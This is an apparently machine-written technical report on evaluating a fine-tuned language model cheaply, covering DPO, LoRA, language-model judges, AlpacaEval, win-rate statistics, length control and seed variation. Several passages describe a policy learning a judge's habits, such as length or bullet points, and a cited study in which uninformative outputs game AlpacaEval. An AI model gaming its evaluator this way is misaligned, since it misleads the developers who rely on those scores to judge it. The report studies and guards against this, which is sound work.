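# Checking a fine-tuned model on a small budget when no gold-standard evaluator is available

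## What a small fine-tuning project has to check, and with what

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a fairly small set of examples, so that the model does some task better or behaves more as its developers intend. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, called tokens, and writes by choosing one token after another. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, and the developers have to measure whether the change improved the answers. Most would trust careful reading by competent people, the gold standard for this kind of work, but few small projects can afford much of it.

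For example, a small team might want an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) to give clearer and more useful answers to everyday questions. The team trains the model on preference data and sets aside 300 prompts, called the held-out set, which it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. The fine-tuned model and the baseline, which is the same model before preference training, then each answer all 300 prompts. A commercial language model, paid for by the call, picks the better answer to each prompt. The team also has time to label about 60 of the pairs by hand.

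Suppose the paid model picks the new answer on 174 of the 300 prompts. The win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, is then 58%. The team wants to report that its model improved.

### How the model gets its training

Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts with good answers to make those answers more probable. Someone has to write the answers, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore also use preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. The mark only ranks the two answers against each other, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they may both be wrong. Lambert also notes that many newcomers have an AI system mark the pairs instead of people, and the example team does the same.

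Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 0.5.

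Now suppose the developers want the policy (the model in training) to earn high scores without straying far from a fixed reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best such policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The hidden score has then dropped out, and only probabilities that the two models supply remain. Let $s(x,y)$ be the amount by which the policy's log-probability for an answer exceeds the reference model's:

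$$s(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss on a single preference pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs. In these formulas:

- $y_w$ is the preferred answer to the prompt $x$, and $y_l$ is the other one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with trainable weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$.
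- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning.

At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1)$, or $-\log 0.73$, which is 0.31. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $s$, so it can also fall while both answers become less probable, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls more. A falling loss therefore doesn't establish that the model now writes better answers.

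Retraining all 7 billion weights takes more memory than many small teams have. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offer a way round this, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $W_0$ is $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$, a common size in models of this class, and the rank is 8, the team trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

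In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. Removing $BA$ later restores that model, so the team can use it as both the DPO reference and the evaluation baseline without storing a second copy. $A$ starts with random numbers, which is one reason two runs of the same recipe produce different models.

### Reward models and language-model judges

DPO leaves the score $r$ implicit, while a reward model is a separate network that computes it. Developers usually take the model after supervised fine-tuning, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train on preference pairs with the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Like DPO's loss, this one depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a 5 on one prompt can't be compared with a 3 on another.

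A language-model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate answers. It receives the question, one or more answers and perhaps some criteria, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Several groups tried this in 2023, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They did so because the standard benchmarks of the time, largely questions with short checkable answers, could hardly distinguish a chat assistant from the raw model behind it, though users strongly preferred the assistant. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They then compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students.

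On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases and two humans agreed with each other in 81%, against 50% for chance. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for chance. These figures average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart. A fine-tuned model and its baseline are usually similar in quality, so the example team should expect agreement closer to 70% if its judge behaves as GPT-4 did.

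A judge can compare two answers or score each one alone. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call these pairwise and pointwise evaluation in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, and warn that one does not convert reliably into the other. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet choose B when comparing them directly. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences better. Single scores require fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but they produce more ties. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the two formats agreed 97% of the time when both named a winner, and 70% when ties counted. The example team has only two models to compare and a small difference to find, so it has good reason to choose pairwise comparison.

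### Why the gold standard is missing

A program can mark tasks that have an answer key, such as a multiple-choice exam or a sum. Nobody can write a key for a request such as MT-Bench's travel blog post about Hawaii, since many different posts would be good. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they penalize a good answer that is worded differently.

People can judge such answers, but they disagree. Even excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues' labelers differed on about one comparison in five. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two well-trained models, two humans agreed only 65% of the time. A single human label is therefore a noisy measure of what people want, and some pairs may have no clear majority preference.

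The price of an automated judge is easy to work out. *SP^2DPO* (2026) warns that judge calls can dominate the budget of a DPO experiment, and lists what to include in the estimate, namely the number of prompts, the calls per prompt, the input and output tokens, the price of each, and an allowance for retries. The example here assumes 1,500 input tokens (instructions, question and two answers) and 300 output tokens per call. Because judges tend to favor one position, the team runs each comparison twice with the answers in opposite order, for a total of 600 calls. The prices below are in US dollars and come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, as listed in November 2026.

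| Judge | Million input tokens | Million output tokens | One call | 600 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.024 | 14.40 |

Anthropic halves these rates for batched calls, which don't return immediately. A judge that reasons at length costs more, since output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens, but one full evaluation is still cheap. The cost grows when a team evaluates dozens of intermediate versions on several benchmarks.

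The cost of human judgments depends heavily on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling a short TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents with human workers and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports 41 cents per example for crowdworkers who decided whether the word "they" was singular or plural. It also reports 60 cents per correct answer, which implies that nearly a third of the answers were wrong. The cost per usable example was 93 cents, because the researchers paid everyone but kept only some workers' answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise comparisons and gave 1,539 scores against a rubric. The paper values their time at 48,500 dollars, or about 16 dollars a judgment. At that rate, the example project's 300 comparisons would cost about 4,700 dollars.

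Comparing two answers to an everyday question is harder than interpreting a pronoun and easier than assessing legal work. The team could perhaps buy 300 crowd labels for a few hundred dollars, but it would have to find out how good they were. Labeling 60 pairs itself would take the team three hours at three minutes a pair, and it would know how much care went into the labels.

### Three questions inside one win rate

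The reported 58% could be misleading for three independent reasons. The difference may be due to chance, the judge may not measure what people want, or the model may have learned the judge's habits instead of the task.

The win rate depends partly on which prompts are chosen. With 300 prompts and no ties, a model exactly as good as its baseline would score between about 44% and 56% in 95 out of 100 tests. The team's 58% is just outside that range. To account for this chance variation, the team needs a confidence interval around the win rate, which it can compute from the verdicts it already has. But the interval covers only variation from the choice of prompts. The seed, the number that starts a run's random choices, fixes the initial values of $A$ and the order of the training data, and another seed might have produced a model that scores 54%. To measure that variation, the team has to train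 again with only the seed changed.

Adding more prompts will not show whether the judge measures what people want. With 3,000 prompts, the range expected from chance shrinks to less than two points either side of 50%, but a judge with the wrong preferences is as wrong as before. Rafailov and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by the older method of reinforcement learning. They tried two sets of instructions for GPT-4 as the judge. Asked only which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 gave the DPO model a win rate of 47%, which would count as a loss. When the instructions also mentioned conciseness, the win rate was 54%. Human readers gave the DPO model a win rate of 58%, on 272 responses.

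In the same data, GPT-4 agreed with humans on individual cases slightly more often under the instructions that got the winner wrong (70%) than under the others (67%). Checking a judge's agreement rate is therefore not enough, because the win rate also depends on whether the judge's errors favor one side. The check needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs the judge compared, known as a calibration set, with a record of which way each disagreement went. The team's 60 labels can serve for this, but they can't replace the judge, because a win rate from 60 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is more than the gain in question. They also give only a rough test of the judge, since agreement on 48 of the 60 would mean a true rate somewhere between about 70% and 90%.

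Training creates a risk that the policy learns the judge's habits. In the example team's project, a language model marked the preference pairs (the training judge), and a paid model compares the finished answers (the evaluation judge). If both judges share a bias, the DPO loss trains the policy to satisfy it, and the evaluation then counts the result as a win. A preference for certain formatting is a plausible example. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 30 pairs with one side in Markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the Markdown side 57% of the time, and four of five language-model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With only 60 human verdicts, luck could explain part of the smallest gap but hardly the largest. A policy could win many comparisons with such judges by learning to use bullet points.

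Training pushes the model towards whatever the training judge overrates. If the judge's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, this is called over-optimization. A calibration set drawn only from the baseline's answers would miss the problem, so the human labels have to cover answers from the finished model too. A second judge, from another developer and not used in training, is also useful, because a gain that appears only under the training judge is suspect.

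Tasks with an answer key measure something narrower than a judge does, but their results don't depend on the judge's taste. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a raw language model, on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average score for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They took this to mean that fine-tuning on a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 scores highly, and that people probably like too, without adding much knowledge. The improvement may well have been real for someone who wanted a pleasant assistant, but the doubled score did not show that the model knew more.

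## Measuring a win rate: AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which a language-model judge measures a model's win rate over a fixed baseline. Researchers at Stanford released it in 2023 as a quick substitute for human evaluation, and many papers on preference training report scores on it. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model that produced the official scores, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because a small project can copy it for a few dollars and fix some of its weaknesses.

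### The prompts, the baseline and the judge

The prompts came from an earlier Stanford project. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator for research on preference training, with language models in place of human labelers. The researchers wanted to test the trained models on the kinds of requests people send to a chatbot. They had real requests from a public demonstration of Alpaca, a fine-tuned model, but couldn't publish them for privacy reasons, so they used them as a guide for combining five public test sets. The resulting set has 805 prompts: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. One prompt is "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", and another is a request for help with handwriting.

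According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, each tested model answered all 805 prompts, and a judge model compared every answer with a baseline model's. At first the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4. In January 2024 the developers released AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. A full run of this version cost less than 10 dollars and took under three minutes.

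*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the judge's prompt. The prompt presents the task as compiling a leaderboard, and contains the instruction and two answers labeled "m" and "M". The judge must reply with only the label of the better answer. The software put the answers in random order to offset position bias.

In the first version, a preferred answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0, and two identical answers scored 0.5 each. Version 2.0 instead used the probability that the judge gave to each answer's label, so if the judge put 70% on the new model's answer, the model scored 0.7 for that prompt. The win rate was the model's average score over the 805 prompts.

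The developers checked the original GPT-4 judge on about 650 prompts, each with four human labels. It agreed with the majority of the labelers 69.2% of the time, while a single labeler agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. A thousand human labels cost $300, and a thousand GPT-4 verdicts cost $13.60. But a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, so a judge could come close to human-level agreement on these prompts without understanding the answers.

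### What researchers use now

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date of gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as judge and baseline. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (February 2026) still used it for both. Researchers who want to use the 805 prompts now have to pick another judge. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, and *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini with a different judge prompt. A 30% win rate in one of these set-ups doesn't mean the same thing as 30% in another, even though the papers all call the benchmark AlpacaEval.

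Arena-Hard is the closest thing AlpacaEval has to a successor. Its version 2.0 has 500 difficult user requests, many of them about software or mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge writes its own answer to the prompt, compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with their order reversed. Arena-Hard suits strong general-purpose models, but a project that fine-tunes a small model for everyday questions learns more from held-out prompts that resemble its users' questions. It can use the public benchmarks' method with those prompts.

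### A procedure for a small project

The example team can compare its fine-tuned model with the baseline on its 300 held-out prompts as follows:

1. Generate one answer per prompt from each model, with the same system message, sampling temperature and length limit.
2. Show the judge both answers and make it choose one. Then swap the answers and ask again in a fresh call.
3. Give the fine-tuned model 1 point if the judge chose its answer both times, 0 if the judge chose the baseline's answer both times, and half a point if the choice changed with the order.
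4. Average the points over all the prompts.

With $W$ wins and $T$ ties on $n$ prompts, the win rate is

$$p=\frac{W+\tfrac12 T}{n}$$

A win rate of 58% on 300 prompts could, for instance, come from 150 wins, 48 ties and 102 losses, since $150+24=174$.

Models should be compared under the same settings, because the effect of a different setting can be mistaken for a difference between models. When the Stanford group turned AlpacaFarm's test into AlpacaEval, it raised the maximum answer length from 300 tokens to 2,000. AlpacaEval's documentation says this change alone makes the old and new results incomparable.

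The second call prevents the order of the answers from deciding close cases. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare Qwen1.5-72B-Chat with Claude 3 Sonnet, two models of similar quality, on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. It named the same winner in both orders on only 473. On the other 332, a single call would have recorded a win or a loss that depended on the order. Position bias varies a good deal among current judges (see the 2026 audit later in this report), but the second call costs little regardless of how biased the judge is.

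Xu and colleagues found that letting the judge declare a tie made its verdicts depend more on position. It is therefore better to make the judge pick a winner in each order and count a tie when the two verdicts disagree.

### The standard error and the number of prompts

The standard error measures how much a win rate typically varies with the choice of prompts. If each prompt yields either a win or a loss, it is

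$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for 200 prompts and 1.8 for AlpacaEval's 805. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate.

Ties make the result a little more precise, because half a point is never far from the average. If $t$ is the share of ties, the exact expression is

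$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)-t/4}{n}}$$

For the 150 wins, 48 ties and 102 losses, $t$ is 0.16 and the standard error is 2.6 points instead of 2.8, which gives an interval of about 53% to 63%. If 41% of the pairs are ties, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison, judging both orders improves precision as much as adding about 70% more prompts would. A team with unlimited prompts would do slightly better to use the second call on a new prompt, but small projects usually run out of good prompts first.

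The interval is computed after the test. Before it, the team needs to know how many prompts it should collect, and this depends on the size of the gain it hopes to detect. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference, in either direction, between two equally good models. Suppose it also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For a true win rate $p$ and no ties, it needs about

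$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

prompts. The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is $0.98+0.42=1.40$ and the bottom is 0.05. Their ratio is 28, and its square is 784, so the team needs roughly 780 prompts.

| True win rate | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
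| 58% | 300 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

A power of 90% requires about a third more comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines how judges of medical answers treat their own work, planned for about 114 comparisons to distinguish 65% from 50% with 90% power.

The example team's 300 prompts are about enough to detect a true win rate of 58%. If the true rate is 55%, the team has only a 41% chance of a significant result, so failing to find one would be weak evidence against a real improvement. With 300 prompts and no ties, a result in favor of the new model is significant only if the measured win rate is about 56% or more, so any significant result in its favor would overstate a true rate of 55%.

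AlpacaEval's documentation can make a small test look more powerful than it is for a fine-tuned model, which usually scores close to the model it started from. On AlpacaEval's short leaderboard, 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but those models' win rates ran from 15% to 95%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that open-ended prompts tend to shrink the margin between models, while prompts that bring out their differences reduce the number of judgments needed. A team may reasonably concentrate on the kinds of request its training was meant to improve, provided it chooses the prompts before seeing any results and describes the choice when reporting the win rate.

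The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. Ten paraphrases of one question count as ten prompts in the formula but contain little more information than one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that computes error bars for such grouped data from a table of individual results.

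If a team can't find more prompts, it can generate several answers per prompt from each model and average the points for that prompt before computing the standard error. Averaging removes part of the variation between a model's answers to the same question, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds is typically larger than the variation between questions. The standard error still doesn't include the variation between training runs, which is measured in the next section.

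### Length control, step by step

AlpacaEval's early judges favored long answers, and developers could exploit this. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers changed with the prompt. When they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate was 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information, its win rate was 22.9%.

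They proposed to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. Their tool is a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and turns the sum into a probability with the same function $\sigma$ that appears in the Bradley–Terry model. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$\sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta_x/s\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

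- The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term contains $\Delta_x$, the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $s$, the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than the other, further length has little effect. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length moves the judge.
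- In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ represents how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

Fitting takes two stages. Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of every prompt from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 of them. They then held those values fixed and fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that a new entry wouldn't change older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and averaged the predictions over the $n$ prompts:

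$$p_{\text{LC}}=\frac1n\sum_x \sigma\big((\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 58% into 42%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 51.6% when it was told to be detailed to 41.9% when it was told to be concise. Some positions on the leaderboard changed a lot. A Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. After length control, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

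Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With length control, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for that increase was 0.07, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The evidence that length control makes the score harder to inflate is stronger than the evidence that it brings the ranking closer to human votes.

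A project with two models doesn't have results from a hundred others to estimate each prompt's difficulty. It can leave out the prompt term and fit $\sigma(\theta+\phi\tanh(\Delta_x/s))$ to its own verdicts, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose the fit gives $\theta = 0.12$ and $\phi = 0.5$. When the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer, its predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.12+0.38)$, or 62%. At equal length, the chance is $\sigma(0.12)$, or 53%, which is the length-controlled win rate. To estimate the uncertainty in this rate, the team can draw 300 prompts at random from its 300, allowing repeats, and refit the regression. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the win rate varies.

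If nearly all the new answers are longer, the data contain few pairs of equal length, and the 53% depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A cruder check that needs no curve is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this with answers picked by two reward models, keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. Depending on the setting, 100 to 250 pairs remained, and the improved reward model's win rates were 58%, 57% and 52%. Even with 250 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about six points, so the 52% is not evidence of a gain. This check discards too much data to settle a small difference, but a team should worry if it contradicts the regression.

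The regression can also include other surface features, such as the presence of a list, but it corrects only for the features someone thought to include. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a constant, uninformative output can score highly on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with length control, and on similar benchmarks. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers before trusting any win rate.

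### When the longer answer is better

Length control can also remove part of a real improvement from the win rate. If training teaches a model to include a step that it used to leave out of its instructions, its answers get longer because they are more complete, but the regression attributes part of the gain to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long. That may be the wrong comparison for a question about the causes of the Great Depression.

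In AlpacaEval's human data, crowdworkers also favored longer answers. When the lengths of two answers clearly differed, they chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. By these figures, the judge favored longer answers only slightly more than the crowdworkers did. The benchmark's developers were reluctant to conclude that people want longer answers. They had noticed that their crowdworkers favored length and lists over factual accuracy, and suspected that the way they had collected the labels was responsible.

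*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that length is mostly a sign of how much information an answer contains. In its experiments, a prompt written to draw out more useful information raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. As an alternative to the regression, the paper proposes comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length.

However, a judge may prefer the more informative answer even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice 32% of the time, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. On data rebalanced so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. The judges had done well largely because informative answers were right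 more often in the original data. A text-only judge may well have the same bias, which would raise the win rate of a model that learns to add plausible but false details.

The team should report both win rates and decide before the test which one is the main result. If the raw figure is 58% and the length-controlled one 53%, most of the gain is associated with length, and further regression can't determine whether the extra text is any good. Someone has to read perhaps 20 of the pairs with the largest differences in length and check whether the added sentences are correct and useful. Those hand-picked pairs should stay out of the calibration set.

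### Choosing what to compare with

AlpacaEval compared every model with the same baseline, so a leaderboard of 100 models needed 100 sets of comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. The method assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair, and they then made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them. Part of that instability must be ordinary noise, since several models were within a point or two of each other. But the win rates were also inconsistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus with 68%, but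 its observed win rate was 72%.

On single prompts, the judge's verdicts were non-transitive more often for three models of similar quality (8.5% of prompts) than for three far apart in quality (4.0%). Most of these contradictions averaged out over the 805 prompts as long as the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders. When Xu and colleagues kept only one call per comparison, in a random order, the overall results formed a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

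A team that only wants to know whether training helped can avoid the problem by comparing the fine-tuned model directly with the original, since preferences can be non-transitive only among three or more models. The team can then also let the judge reason before it answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reasoning more than doubled the number of non-transitive cases, but it also raised the number of prompts with the same winner in both orders from 473 to 572.

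Direct comparison also needs fewer judgments. Suppose that on 805 prompts the original model wins 40% against some third model and the fine-tuned one wins 45%, a gain of 5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fine-tuned model should win about 55% of direct comparisons with the original, which is also about 5 points over an even 50%. Both methods show a similar gain, but the direct win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, while the difference between the other two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their errors are independent. Measuring that difference also takes twice as many judgments.

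Comparing two models indirectly, through a third, works less well when the third is much stronger. If the two models win only 5% and 6% of the time against it, the better one should again win about 55% of direct comparisons, but the gap between their measured win rates is only one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter model could easily have a win rate this low on AlpacaEval 2.0, where Alpaca 7B had a raw win rate of 2.6%.

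A team that does use a third model should subtract the two scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error from those differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. This usually reduces the standard error, because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Subtracting the scores can't recover the information lost on prompts where both models get the same verdict.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss by using each of 22 models as the baseline on Arena-Hard-v2.0. The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3 beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. With o3 as the baseline, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of the prompts on average, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the highest share for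 any baseline.

They then calculated how many prompts are needed to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% with 80% power. Comparing the two models directly takes 617 prompts if every prompt produces a winner, which is lower than the 780 above because they tested for a difference in one direction only. Comparing each with a third model instead takes 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. Direct comparisons also produce ties, so they reduce the number of prompts by less than these figures suggest, but they need only one comparison per prompt instead of two.

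Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing every pair directly when there are three or fewer models, and using a natural baseline where one exists. For a fine-tuned model, that baseline is the model before fine-tuning. A shared baseline makes sense for ranking many versions, and it should be a model of middling strength among those tested.

The direct win rate depends on how good the original model was. A fine-tuned model can win 58% of its comparisons with a poor original model and still give answers that nobody would want to use. If the team's users could choose another model of similar size, it is worth paying to compare the fine-tuned model directly with that one too.

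## Random variation between runs: three small fine-tuning studies

The standard errors in the previous section don't include variation between training runs. The noise floor is the spread of results from repeating one recipe with nothing deliberately changed. A team that ignores it may credit a new dataset or loss function with a gain that rerunning the old recipe could have produced.

The team needs to measure the noise floor if it wants to claim that DPO on its preference data improves this kind of model, because one training run is a single observation of the method's effect. For a claim about only the model it plans to release, the interval around the 58% is enough, since nobody will use the models it might have trained with other seeds.

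### One recipe, three seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Their main experiments used LoRA on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token. They scored each fine-tuned model on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. None beat the original model, so they blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more versions of the dataset. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed.

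| Seed | Average accuracy (%) | Logic (%) | Answers not in the requested form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The average scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. This variation can't come from the test, because the questions were the same each time and the models always wrote the most probable token (greedy decoding). Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual error bar for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, which covers only the choice of questions. They describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If 3.4 is a 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between training runs is about two and a half times that.

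Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than 7.7 points, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They had attributed differences to better data selection, a better corpus and a changed training schedule. Their selection method scored each example by how much visible checking and backtracking its reasoning contained, and kept the 15,607 with the highest scores. They predicted that this would beat a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, and the one trained on the random sample scored 69.0. With one run of each and this much noise, the test also couldn't have ruled out a real advantage of several points.

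On the logic questions, the model in the low run recognized only 17% of true statements as true, compared with 85% under a different seed, because it had shifted towards answering "unknown". Other measurements hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek practically all the time, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. A team therefore has to measure the noise floor separately for each quantity it reports.

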